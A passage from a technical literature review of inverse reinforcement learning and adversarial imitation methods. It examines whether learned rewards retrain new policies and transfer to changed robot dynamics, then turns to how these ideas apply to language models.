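| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

The new policies did about as well as the originals, and better in Ant. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL passed the test as easily as f-IRL, so the choice of h can't explain the result. Both methods represent the reward with a separate network and update it through small corrections that vanish once the learner matches the expert.

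A new policy trained on AIRL's frozen reward reached a ratio of −0.03 on HalfCheetah, the only robot on which this was tried with AIRL. This is weak evidence about forgetting, because AIRL's original policy had reached only 0.19, so this implementation of AIRL had never learned the task.

They also took rewards learned from an ordinary Ant and used them to train new policies on an Ant with two shrunken, disabled legs. These policies had returns of 141.1 with f-IRL's reward, 145.5 with maximum-entropy IRL's and 130.3 with AIRL's, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. A GAIL policy transferred without retraining scored −29.9. The policies trained on learned rewards therefore moved the damaged robot forward, but earned less than half the return of the policy trained on the true reward. Even a stationary reward can fail when the starting positions change. In the point task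 of Szot and colleagues, f-IRL's reward trained new policies well from the original starting positions but badly from new ones.

### Why fast training loops produce rewards that fail

Classical IRL algorithms solve the whole reinforcement learning problem for each new reward, so every round effectively tests whether that reward can train a policy from scratch. The alternating loop of GAIL and AIRL does not include this test.

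In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found that rewards from a GAIL-style loop consistently fail this check. They learned a reward from 100 expert trajectories, then used its final version to train new policies. In Ant, the new policy's true return was negative. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, learning stalled below the expert's level. The discriminator received only states, and training included a gradient penalty and a declining learning rate, so these precautions are not enough to make a reward reusable.

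IRL++ makes three main changes to the loop. First, a buffer keeps the trajectories of all past policies, and the discriminator trains on all of them. Second, five discriminators train in parallel, each on data from its own policy, and the learned reward is their average. Third, the algorithm occasionally replaces a policy with a randomly initialised one, so that the discriminator trains again on the behaviour of an untrained policy. These replacements become less frequent as training goes on.

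New policies trained on the IRL++ reward did much better, although in Walker and Ant they learned slowly. Sapora and colleagues also measured how well different versions of the learned reward correlated with the true one. These are the results with five policies training in parallel:

| Version | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 0.14 |
| Ordinary loop with buffer | 0.43 |
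| Ordinary loop with resets | 0.63 |
| All changes | 0.67 |
| All changes except the buffer | 0.57 |
| All changes except the resets | 0.25 |

Resets mattered most, which fits the forgetting explanation. A larger reward network made the correlation worse, so a lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the problem. With a single policy instead of five, the correlation was only 0.41 with the full set of changes and −0.02 with the ordinary loop.

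The comparison may exaggerate the value of resets. It uses the states the learner visited, and resets widen the range of those states, which usually raises a correlation even if the reward is no more accurate. Correlation can also understate a reward's quality, because potential-based shaping can lower the correlation without changing the optimal policy.

### Shaping that speeds up retraining

Even a correct reward can take a long time to learn from. Earlier sections treated shaping as a nuisance, but Sapora and colleagues add it deliberately, as a separate term

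F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

computed from the state that the robot actually reaches. The shaping theorem then applies in any environment, and anyone who doesn't want the term can remove it. The reward underneath depends only on the state and stays as it was.

The ideal potential Φ, the optimal policy's value function, is rarely available. The obvious substitute is the critic from the expert's own training, but that critic was trained mostly on states a good policy visits, and a new policy needs help in the states it reaches while it is still bad. When Sapora and colleagues used this critic as the potential for the IRL++ reward, it helped in Ant and slowed learning in the other three environments.

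They therefore search for a potential that makes learning fast, using evolution strategies. Each generation makes 64 copies of the potential network and adds random noise to each copy's weights. It then trains a new policy with each copy and measures the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the policy improves sooner. The potential's parameters φ move towards the noise that worked best:

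φ_new = φ + (β / Nσ) Σ_i A_i ε_i,

where β is the step size, N is the number of copies, σ is the scale of the noise, ε_i is the noise in copy i and A_i is its area. The true reward is unknown, so the curve shows the learned reward. On the last step of an episode, the shaping term returns the robot to its starting potential, so the terms add up to zero. Otherwise the search could increase the area by inflating the potential without making the policy learn any faster.

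With the evolved potential, new policies matched or exceeded the expert in Hopper and Humanoid, and in Ant they scored thousands of points more than with the ordinary IRL reward. The potential also helped when the environment was changed so that the robot took a random action 5% of the time, or so that its limb lengths and joint ranges varied. It improved final performance as well as learning speed. Shaping can't change which policy is optimal, so the policies trained without it must have stopped short of the optimum.

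The search takes a lot of compute, with 19,200 training runs over 300 generations. In Hopper and Walker, each run covered only the first 20% of normal training, but the total still equals 3,840 full runs. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that in the real world the search would probably use more resources than it saves. They recommend it for cases where the search can run in a simulator that needs little compute and the final training happens on a real system.

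A learned reward can serve as the potential in reward shaping. Ni and colleagues learned a reward from an expert that visits every part of a square room equally often. This reward increased with distance from the robot's starting corner. They gave the robot a goal that was hard to find, with distracting rewards along the way, and added the learned reward as a shaping term. This made soft actor-critic much more likely to solve the task. An engineer with a correct but sparse task reward could reuse an uncertain learned reward this way, since errors in the learned reward might slow learning but would not change the optimal policy.

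### Averaging past discriminators

Luo and colleagues address forgetting without changing how the policy trains. Their method, DARL, saves a copy of the discriminator every five iterations. After 500 iterations it has 100 copies, and the final reward is the average of −log(1 − D) over all of them.

In the line example above, the five versions average 1 at the expert's position and −0.2 at every position from 1 to 5. Averaging removes the barrier at 1, so a new policy no longer loses anything by approaching the expert. But the reward is flat from 5 to 1, so averaging doesn't necessarily replace the misleading signal with a useful one. A real network's scores also spread to neighbouring states, which may supply some of the missing slope.

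The second part of DARL tries to prevent entanglement while still allowing the reward to depend on actions. One encoder turns the state into a short code, and another does the same for the action. The discriminator receives only the combined code z. Meanwhile, a further network q learns to predict the next state from z, and the encoders train to reduce

E[log q(s′ | z)] − E[log q(s̃′ | z)],

where s′ is the real next state and s̃′ is the next state from some other, randomly chosen transition. The expression is zero when the code predicts the real next state no better than a random one. A discriminator that can't work out the next state can't store a shaping term that depends on it. The encoders are separate because a joint one could calculate the next state internally.

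This removes useful information too. In the earlier two-action environment, action a always leads to x and action b always leads to y, so any code that distinguishes the actions also reveals the next state. Hiding the next state completely would force the reward to ignore the action, so it could no longer penalize the effort that a requires. A walking robot's next state is also very similar to its current one, so hiding the next state completely would remove most of the information about the current state. The method depends on a weight η that sets how much to hide.

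In one study, researchers learned rewards from eight demonstrations per robot, then trained new policies while gravity varied between about half and almost twice its normal strength. They measured reward consistency, the fraction of policy updates for which the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction. A reward unrelated to the true one would score about 0.5.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
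|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with a buffer of old data | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GAIL with an information bottleneck | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| State-only AIRL | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| State-action AIRL | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Bad imitation doesn't explain the low scores. GAIL's own policy in Ant matched the expert, with a return of 2,968 compared with 2,958, yet only 26% of a new policy's updates under its frozen reward went in the right direction. The measure counts tiny changes as much as large ones, so it is a poor guide to how good the final policy is. But DARL also did best on returns. Policies trained on its reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, while the other methods' rewards failed to train a policy.

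Keeping old data helped with three robots but hurt with HalfCheetah, where consistency fell from 0.63 to 0.33. Sapora and colleagues found a buffer of old data useful in their ablation, so whether it helps probably depends on the rest of the configuration.

Ablations suggest that the two parts of DARL solve different problems. With the ensemble but no hiding penalty, a new HalfCheetah policy learned under normal gravity but learned nothing when gravity varied. Larger ensembles generally did better. Under normal gravity, the full method's reward trained new policies to the expert's level on every robot except Hopper, where removing the penalty worked better.

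The results were sensitive to η, and Luo and colleagues used values from 0.0003 for Hopper and Walker2d to 1 for Ant. Someone without the true reward would have no obvious way to find the right value in this range. When Luo and colleagues changed joint damping as well as gravity, DARL's reward in Ant trained a policy that did much worse than the old GAIL policy did without retraining. They suggest that Ant's many state and action dimensions make it hard for the encoders to separate out the dynamics.

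### Too few examples of failure

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) found that retraining can fail in preference learning, where the reward network learns from choices between two short recordings of behaviour instead of from demonstrations. A policy trains on the current reward and its behaviour provides new recordings, then the network learns from choices between them. In these experiments, a computer made the choices using the true reward.

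One HalfCheetah experiment kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the policy trained between rounds of data collection. Over 50 rounds, a total of 1 million training steps gave 20,000 steps per round, and 8 million gave 160,000. More training raised the original policy's true return but lowered the return of new policies trained on the final reward. Choosing a reward by the original policy's return alone would therefore have favored the one that was worse for retraining.

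The likely explanation is the mix of behaviour in the recordings. With 8 million steps the policy became good quickly, so nearly all the recordings showed good behaviour, whereas those from 1 million steps covered bad, mediocre and good behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to good behaviour and has too few examples of the transition from bad to good.

This failure doesn't require forgetting, because preference learning keeps the old comparisons and continues to train on them. It also suggests a limit to the buffers in IRL++ and similar methods, because a buffer filled mainly with the behaviour of competent policies still gives the reward network few examples of unskilled behaviour. Resetting the policy adds new examples of it.

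The effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid, where new policies did as well after long training as after short. McKinney and colleagues point out that in such a simple environment a policy tends either to find the optimum or to fail completely, which leaves little room for gradual decline.

Another of their grids shows that ensembles can help. It has 20 × 20 cells in two rooms with a narrow doorway between them, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original policy spends most of its time there, so the data contain little information about the outside room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies did equally well in both cases, so their scores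 did not show the difference.

The single networks sometimes gave very high rewards to cells outside the data, and new policies went there. Suppose that 200 unvisited cells have a true reward of 0, and that a network's errors there are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will be about 2.7 on average. If the best visited cell scores 2, the policy will leave it for an unvisited cell with a true reward of 0. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the largest error to about 1.2, so the policy will stay in the visited cell. Networks trained on the same data may share some errors, which averaging does not remove.

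DARL instead uses its ensemble to preserve information that the individual members have lost. The members come from different moments in one training run, whereas five networks trained side by side can all forget the same early policies.

### Results from 2026

Chen and colleagues' loop-free method avoids the moving policy by training each network once against a fixed target. The reward network trains on demonstrations and trajectories from a simple reference policy, which can be as crude as random actions. Its training data therefore include unskilled behaviour throughout training.

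New soft actor-critic policies trained on the learned reward in three mazes and a simulated kitchen had success rates that were the best or close to the best among nine methods in most settings. Across six tasks, the learned reward had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true one, compared with 0.69 for the single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues and 0.66 for AIRL. For the two harder manipulation tasks, pushing a block and turning a pen, the main comparison tested whether the reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones, instead of retraining a policy. A reward can pass that test and still have peaks that a new policy would exploit. Results also got worse with fewer demonstrations, because the first stage learns from small variations around the expert's actions.

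*IR³* (2026) reports that a language model trained on a recovered reward won 48.1% of comparisons with the original, where 50% would mean the two were equal.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, found that a new policy can do far better than the original. PEMIRL, an IRL method that also infers a hidden context behind each demonstration, produced a policy that reached only 4.2% of held-out destinations. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's frozen reward reached 59.2%, about the same as with AIRL's reward (59.1%) and far above random behaviour (8.9%). Training on a frozen GAIL discriminator gave a similar result (61.7%), although a fully converged discriminator would have given the new policy no learning signal.

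These results may challenge the forgetting explanation less than they seem to. If the original policy never becomes good, the discriminator keeps training on bad behaviour and so cannot forget it. PEMIRL's reward fits this case, but GAIL's would fit only if its policy also stayed well short of the expert.

The same study compared several implementations. One predicted the demonstrations best, but new policies trained on its frozen reward reached only 35% of destinations on average, with a margin of 24 percentage points between random seeds. A good fit to the demonstrations therefore did not show that the reward was reusable, and a single retraining run could have made the reward look either useful or nearly worthless.

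## Transfer tests under changed dynamics

The retraining test keeps the dynamics fixed, so a reward that passes it can still be wrong when the dynamics change, for example when a maze wall moves or a robot's leg breaks. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL's rewards under changes like these when they introduced the method, and several later papers reuse their maze and damaged robot.

### The original experiments

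The smallest test in "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" used randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. Any action in state 0 earned a reward of 1, and all other actions earned 0. The reward and the shaping term were both stored as tables, so neural network approximation error could not affect the results. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward took only the state as input, but it learned a shaped advantage when the action was also an input.

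Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the frozen rewards. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed as well as one trained on the true reward, while the policy trained on the state-action reward did only marginally better than random choice. This failure is expected from the algebra of the unrestricted discriminator, because the new policy repeats the expert's old actions, which now lead to arbitrary states.

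This environment is favourable to a state-only reward. Cao and colleagues' condition gives three equations per state here, or 48 equations in 16 unknowns, and with random transition probabilities, constant functions are almost always the only solutions.

The other two tests use simulated bodies. In the first, a point must reach a goal in a small maze, where a wall forces it to go round on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the second, a four-legged robot called Ant learns to run forwards, and then Fu and colleagues shrink and disable its two front legs. The table gives average returns over five runs, where higher is better. GAN-GCL is a version of guided cost learning whose discriminator judges whole trajectories.

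| Method | Reward's inputs | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's old policy, not retrained | None | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy on the true reward | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL closed 98% of the gap between GAIL's old policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 51% on the damaged ant. The ant did learn a new way of moving. The intact robot ran sideways, while the damaged one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which it could not have learned by copying the expert's actions.

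The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, which differ only in whether the reward takes the action as an input. GAIL's policy was not retrained, so its low scores are weak evidence about GAIL's reward. GAN-GCL's scores are also hard to interpret, because it performed badly even in the unchanged environment.

### The price on the original tasks

Fu and colleagues also measured how well each method imitates when nothing changes, using 50 demonstrations per task and again averaging over five runs.

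| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state and action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

On HalfCheetah, the state-only version closed 67% of the performance gap between a random policy and the expert, while the state-action version slightly outperformed the expert. On Ant, the figures were 73% for the state-only version and 82% for the state-action version, and on the other two tasks the versions were within four percentage points of each other. The state-action version imitated better on all four tasks but failed both transfer tests with simulated bodies, so choosing by imitation score would mean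 picking the wrong version for transfer.

### What the design leaves open

Five runs without error margins are enough to distinguish −8.82 from −31.2 if the runs were reasonably consistent, but they don't show how often a single run fails. In later experiments with the same maze, results varied a lot between runs.

The true rewards also suited a state-only network because they depended mostly or entirely on the state. A point's distance from its goal depends only on the state, and the reward for a running robot is mostly its forward speed, with a small penalty for large actions. These tests don't show how the method performs when the expert's reward depends heavily on actions.

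According to the appendix, AIRL's reward term g was linear in the maze and ant experiments, and only the shaping term h was a neural network. If forward speed is among the inputs, a linear reward needs little more than one large weight to express "run forwards". It has few ways to memorise demonstrations and can't form a separate peak at each recorded state. The original transfer experiments therefore show that removing the action from the reward's inputs helps a simple reward, but they leave open whether the flexible reward networks used in deep IRL would have transferred as well.

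Fu and colleagues had also noticed the forgetting problem, so they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations for both AIRL and GAN-GCL. An implementation without this step is a somewhat different method.

The researchers chose the two changes in dynamics themselves, one for the maze and one for the ant. Both changes kept the task's goal the same but made the old behaviour useless, which is when a state-only reward should have the greatest advantage over a state-action one. A slight change in friction might have shown a much smaller difference between the two rewards.

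### Repeating the maze and the ant

The f-IRL experiments in the previous section are probably not an independent repetition of the ant test for AIRL. Ni and colleagues' scores for AIRL and for the true reward match the original figures to the decimal, and their score for GAIL's policy matches the original maze score, not the ant score. They appear to have copied the published numbers, taking the GAIL score from the wrong column.

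In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) trained AIRL again on both tasks. He replaced the original policy optimiser, TRPO, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data instead of needing fresh data for every update. He also added a gradient penalty and a learned reward for the state after an episode ends. The demonstrations were 50 trajectories from SAC experts, and he ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

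Arnob first compared four ways of training the policy. Two used AIRL's usual reward, f − log π, and two used only the reward term, without the shaping term or −log π. Each pair had a state-only and a state-action version. The state-only reward term alone gave by far the best imitation, but the comparison covered only one task with one seed. Training on the reward term alone has a practical advantage for transfer, because it shows during training whether that term works without the others. In ordinary AIRL, the shaping term helps the policy throughout training, so nobody finds this out until they remove the other terms.

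The learned reward transferred in the maze, but performance varied a lot between runs. It also varied in the original maze, so the changed wall was not the only cause. Transfer failed on the damaged ant.

Arnob suggests that the leg lengths may have favoured the original method and that his own method might work with a different body. His results make this less likely. SAC trained on the true reward averaged 1,089 on the same damaged ant, so a policy can learn to move this body well when the reward is right. The disabled joints are about 150 times harder to move than the others, but the remaining legs are evidently enough.

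Another possible cause is the starting policy. Arnob continued training the old policy instead of starting from random weights, and he notes that that policy explored little. In Szot and colleagues' reaching task, an old policy failed on a reward that trained a new one well. The ant result therefore doesn't show that the reward was bad.

Changes to the policy helped in the maze. Arnob built a policy from several smaller ones, using a gating network to combine them by multiplying their action distributions with learned weights. Retraining only the gating network failed, but retraining the whole policy worked, and with eight smaller policies the results varied less than with ordinary SAC. Starting episodes from states that an expert agent had reached after up to 100 steps also improved the results and made them more consistent. None of these changes altered the reward, so a good part of the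 variation must have come from training the policy. The combined policy still failed on the damaged ant.

The score of 1,089 also means that AIRL's reward may have been better than Fu and colleagues' figure of 130.3 suggests. That figure came from optimising with TRPO, which fell far short of the best possible behaviour even when given the true reward, reaching only 315.5.

### The policy optimiser matters twice

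Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned rewards in one environment with either SAC or PPO (which, like TRPO, needs fresh data), then trained a new policy on each reward in the other environment, again with either SAC or PPO. They compared the four combinations with SAC trained on the true reward and with a random policy.

The transfer tests used five pairs of environments, with five seeds for each pair. Three pairs were mazes: the original pair, in which the wall moved, and two in which the number of walls changed from one to several or from two to several. In the other two pairs, the reward came from the intact ant, and the new policy controlled an ant with disabled legs in one pair and an ant with legs twice as long in the other.

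Rewards learned with PPO and reused with SAC came close to the true reward in all five pairs. Using PPO in both environments gave better results than rewards learned with SAC in the original moved-wall maze, but clearly worse results overall than switching from PPO to SAC. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever optimiser trained the new policy.

The original ant result still holds, and improves, when PPO learns the reward and SAC reuses it. This supports the suspicion that TRPO limited the new policy's performance in 2017. It also fits Arnob's failure on the ant, since he learned the reward with SAC. His partial success in the maze fits less well, but the two SAC versions of AIRL differ in that he trained the policy on the reward term alone and used a gradient penalty.

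Zhang and Zhou argue that a bad reward cannot produce a good policy, so a method only has to ensure that the policy is good. Their results contradict this. SAC imitated faster and better than PPO in the training environments, but only the rewards learned with SAC failed to transfer.

Their explanation for the failure is SAC's entropy bonus. Suppose the expert maximises ordinary return, while the learner also receives a bonus for randomness with weight α. If the learned reward r′ makes the learner behave like the expert, subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

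r′(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s′)] − u(s) + γαE[log π(a′ | s′)],

where u is an arbitrary function of the state. The last term is new. SAC already pays the policy for acting randomly in the next state, so the learned reward has to cancel this payment. Where the expert acts randomly depends on the training dynamics, and so the reward would too.

This derivation doesn't fit the experiments very well. The experts were SAC agents, which also received an entropy bonus, and the extra term disappears if the two bonuses have the same weight. It also disappears if the expert maximises ordinary return and has a single best action in each state, because that action has probability 1 and log 1 = 0. PPO also receives an entropy bonus, because AIRL's reward, f − log π, already includes one, and SAC adds a second.

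A simpler explanation is that the rewards had very different training histories. The PPO version trained for 5 million steps in the mazes and 10 million on the ant, while the SAC version trained for 1.5 million and 3 million. SAC also began performing well sooner, so its discriminator was probably trained on less mediocre behaviour. McKinney and colleagues blamed the same shortage for failures in preference learning.

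A retraining test in the original environments would help decide between these explanations. If the SAC-trained rewards failed there too, the problem would be forgetting or unfinished training, whereas if they failed only after the dynamics changed, it would be entanglement. Zhang and Zhou do not report such a test.

Their algorithm also reuses AIRL's full reward, f − log π, instead of the reward term alone. The shaping part of f should do no harm, because it depends on the state the robot actually reaches. The −log π term is an entropy bonus if π is the new policy. If π is still the old policy, the term rewards the new one for avoiding actions the old one usually took. The description of the algorithm doesn't specify which policy π is, and this could affect the comparison between optimisers.

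A revised version, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), adds several policy updates after each discriminator update to stop the discriminator from overfitting. It also lists three earlier papers, including Arnob's, that reported poor transfer with the SAC version of AIRL, and calls AIRL with SAC an unfair baseline for transfer. The complaint is reasonable if the optimiser matters this much, because poor results with SAC are then weak evidence about AIRL as Fu and colleagues designed it.

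Later the same year, Zhang and colleagues recommended the same combination in their random-matrix paper, but for a different reason. They argued that fresh data keep reward learning stable in the original environment, while SAC's reuse of old data makes learning more efficient in the new one. The evidence for this advice is limited to two kinds of task and learning curves from five seeds. The experiments also used unusually many demonstrations, with a buffer size of one million, so they barely test whether a reward learned from a few demonstrations would transfer.

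### Transferring the policy instead

*oIRL* (Venuto, Precup and colleagues, 2020) divides the expert's behaviour into options, which are small policies that each run for several steps before another takes over. Each option has its own discriminator and state-only reward. For example, one option might learn to reach a gap in a wall and another to go from the gap to the goal.

They prove that each option's reward equals the true reward up to a constant, but the constant can differ between options. This is more harmful than a single constant for the whole task. If one option's reward is 0.5 too high, the robot gains an extra 0.5 for every step it spends in that option, whether or not the option is useful there.

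The transfer experiments don't test the learned rewards, because they run the old policy in the changed environment without retraining it. On an ant with one shortened leg, AIRL's policy scored 134.3, compared with 122.6 for two options, 167.1 for four, and 335.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. When all the legs were twice as long, the scores, in the same order, were −11.6, 4.7, −1.7 and 142.9. Options helped only sometimes, and every transferred policy was nearly useless on the long-legged ant.

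The gains were larger in tasks with obvious stages. When a gap in a row of lava moved from the middle to the right, AIRL scored 0.64, and using four options raised the score to 0.81. In a task where the long-legged ant had to push a block out of the way, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.55, compared with 0.90 for the true reward.

These results are a useful baseline for real transfer tests. On the ant with one shortened leg, AIRL's old policy scored 40% of what a policy trained on the true reward scored. AIRL's retrained policy scored almost the same fraction (41%) on the ant with two disabled legs. A 40% score can therefore come from a mild change that the old policy can still handle, or from a severe one where retraining on the learned reward produced new behaviour. Only the old policy's score in the same environment distinguishes the two cases. On the ant with two disabled legs that score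 was negative, so the retrained policy's performance can be attributed to the learned reward.

### Sampling the changes

Testing a reward under one hand-picked change in dynamics doesn't show how it would perform under others. Luo and colleagues tested more broadly, across a range of gravity strengths, and Villin and colleagues went further, using 1,000 unseen environments.

In additional maze experiments, Villin and colleagues varied how many environments the learner could choose from when asking for demonstrations, using sets of 5, 20 and 100. A learner that chose actively needed fewer demonstrations than one that cycled through the set, even when the set was small. However, a version that chose all its environments before seeing any demonstrations did worse than cycling. The benefit seems to come from reacting to what earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

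These maze results are a weaker test than the 1,000 unseen environments because they measure the worst loss within the set that supplied the demonstrations. The rewards were also linear again. None of these studies combined a flexible reward network with a large random sample of changed dynamics.

### The tests side by side

The table includes tests from earlier in this report in which the dynamics, the robot's body or the goal changed. "True" is the score of a policy trained on the true reward.

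| Study | What changed | Reward's inputs | Did the reward transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Dynamics: new random transitions | State | Yes, equal to the true reward |
| Fu and colleagues | Dynamics: new random transitions | State and action | No, barely better than random |
| Fu and colleagues | Dynamics: moved wall | State | Yes (−8.82; true −8.45) |
| Fu and colleagues | Dynamics: moved wall | State and action | No (−31.2) |
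| Fu and colleagues | Body: two disabled legs | State | Partly (130.3; true 315.5) |
| Fu and colleagues | Body: two disabled legs | State and action | No (−41.4) |
| Arnob | Dynamics: moved wall | State | Yes, but with high variance |
| Arnob | Body: two disabled legs | State | No |
| Zhang and Zhou, reward learned with PPO and reused with SAC | Dynamics: three maze changes; body: disabled or longer legs | State, plus AIRL's shaping and policy terms | Yes, close to the true reward in all five |
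| Zhang and Zhou, reward learned with SAC | The same five changes | The same | No |
| Venuto and colleagues | Dynamics and body | State | Not tested, because the old policy was reused |
| Ni and colleagues (f-IRL) | Body: two disabled legs | State | Partly (141.1; true 315.5) |
| Luo and colleagues (DARL) | Dynamics: gravity | Encoded state and action | Yes, on four robots |
| Luo and colleagues (DARL) | Dynamics: gravity and joint damping, on Ant | Encoded state and action | No, worse than GAIL's old policy |
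| Szot and colleagues | Goal: positions in a much larger cube | State | Partly (success of 76% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL) |
| Villin and colleagues | Dynamics: 1,000 unseen random environments | Features of the state and action | Better from ten environments than from one (worst loss of 0.136 against 0.244) |

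## Evidence from real robots and language models

In the simulated transfer tests, researchers could compare a learned reward with the true one. Nobody knows the true reward when a person drives a real car or writes out a solution to a problem, so researchers have to judge the learned reward by how a robot or language model behaves when using it.

### One recording from a model car

In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a small remote-controlled car to follow a path from a single recorded drive of 240 time steps, or 12 seconds. The recording contained the car's position and velocity but not its steering commands or heading. They trained in a simulator, then ran the learned controller on the real car without further training.

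The method, MPAIL, replaces the policy network with a planner. At every step, the planner samples 512 sequences of ten actions, predicts where each would take the car, and scores the predictions with the learned reward plus the estimated value of the last state. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The reward is AIRL's log D − log(1 − D), computed from two successive states. MPAIL's planner keeps using the reward as the car drives, whereas GAIL normally discards its reward after training and keeps only the policy.

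| What drove the car | Mean distance from the path | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| A planner using GAIL's reward | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

The recorded drive averaged 1.0 m/s. The first two rows come close to a retraining test on real hardware, because they use the same reward with a different way of choosing actions. The planner stayed nearer the path on average, so GAIL's reward contained information that its policy did not use. However, Han and colleagues tuned this planner by hand, which may explain some of the improvement. MPAIL differed from GAIL in both its reward formula and its use of planning during training, so it is unclear from the table which change helped. The table also covers only each method's best five laps, so occasional failures wouldn't appear in it.

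The reward learned from the real recording was almost flat, with values between 0.018 and 0.022, compared with −3 to 3 for simulated demonstrations. A value of 0.02 corresponds to a discriminator output of 0.505, which is barely better than guessing. A planner can still use such small differences in reward if it weights the better plans strongly enough.

During training, the car sometimes drove the wrong way round the track. Its forward speed is positive in both directions, so only the order of two successive positions shows which way it is going. At 1 m/s, positions recorded 50 milliseconds apart differ by 5 centimetres, and Han and colleagues suspect that sensor noise obscured this difference.

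They applied spectral normalisation to the discriminator and write that it "appeared" to improve stability and performance. They used weight decay only for the real car, where it appeared to stabilise training and make it easier to choose a version to deploy. They did not test either effect in a controlled experiment. The real-car run also used relatively more discriminator updates than the simulations, so weight decay was not the only change.

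Han and colleagues tested new starting positions only in simulation. They gave each method four demonstrations that started close together, then placed the car anywhere in a 40-metre square. MPAIL reached the goal from many more places than GAIL's policy, although it planned at most 3 metres ahead. In an ablation without the value estimate, many cars that started facing the wrong way drove about at random and never returned. The reward alone gave them little guidance away from the demonstrations, much as AIRL's reward did in the point task of Szot and colleagues.

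Robotics researchers often reuse a learned reward in a different planner. Han and colleagues cite two examples from off-road driving, in which Lee and colleagues (2022) and Triest and colleagues (2023) learned a cost map with one planner configuration and deployed it with another better suited to real-time control. Changing the planner in this way is a milder change than moving the reward to a different vehicle.

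### What "state-only" means for text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text.

These dynamics are deterministic, and they are reversible because removing the last token recovers both the old text and the action. Any reward r(s, a) for choosing a token can therefore be rewritten as a reward for the resulting text, and vice versa. Han and colleagues note more generally that when transitions are deterministic and invertible, two successive states determine the action. A state-only reward helped the robot in the earlier two-action example because the network had no access to the action. In text, the action is the last token of the new state, so a state-only reward still has access to it.

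The restriction doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity either. Suppose a model answers "3 × 4 =" with two tokens, and the true reward is 1 for "12" and 0 for any other answer. A second reward adds 0.5 for the partial answer "1" and subtracts 0.5 when the next token is added to it. The answer "12" still earns 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) = 1, and "13" still earns 0.5 + (0 − 0.5) = 0. Every answer has the same total under both rewards, so no set of expert answers can distinguish them.

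Identifying a state-only reward requires all states to be linked. In a language model, the states are texts, and two texts are linked only if they differ in just their last token, so this condition is far from met.

This ambiguity does less harm in language models than in robotics, because appending a token always works the same way. It could matter if a length limit cut the answer off after "1", or if someone used the token rewards to find the step where a solution goes wrong. Outside dynamics matter again when a model runs code or talks to a user, because the next state then includes a reply that the model didn't choose. For plain text, the useful transfer tests use new prompts, tasks and models.

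An ordinary language model already implies a reward. It scores every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities with the same formula as maximum-entropy IRL, so we can treat the scores as Q_soft. The implied reward is Q_soft(s, a) − γV_soft(s′). Adding 5 to all the scores that follow a particular text doesn't change the probabilities, but it lowers the implied reward for the token that completed the text and raises the reward for every possible next token.

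Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this connection to fine-tune language models on fixed datasets. Their objective is the usual log-probability of the expert's tokens minus a multiple of the squared implied reward. The penalty favours small rewards among those that fit equally well, which is a convention rather than an inference from evidence about the expert. They report that the method preserves more diversity in the model's outputs than ordinary fine-tuning, and that the model still performs well on the tasks. These results concern the fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether another model could learn from the reward.

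### Reconstructing a known objective

*IR³* is unusual because it has a true reward to compare with. The experiments start with language models trained on known reward models, which other researchers had fitted to people's preferences between answers. The trained model plays the expert, and its earlier version serves as the baseline. The method assumes that

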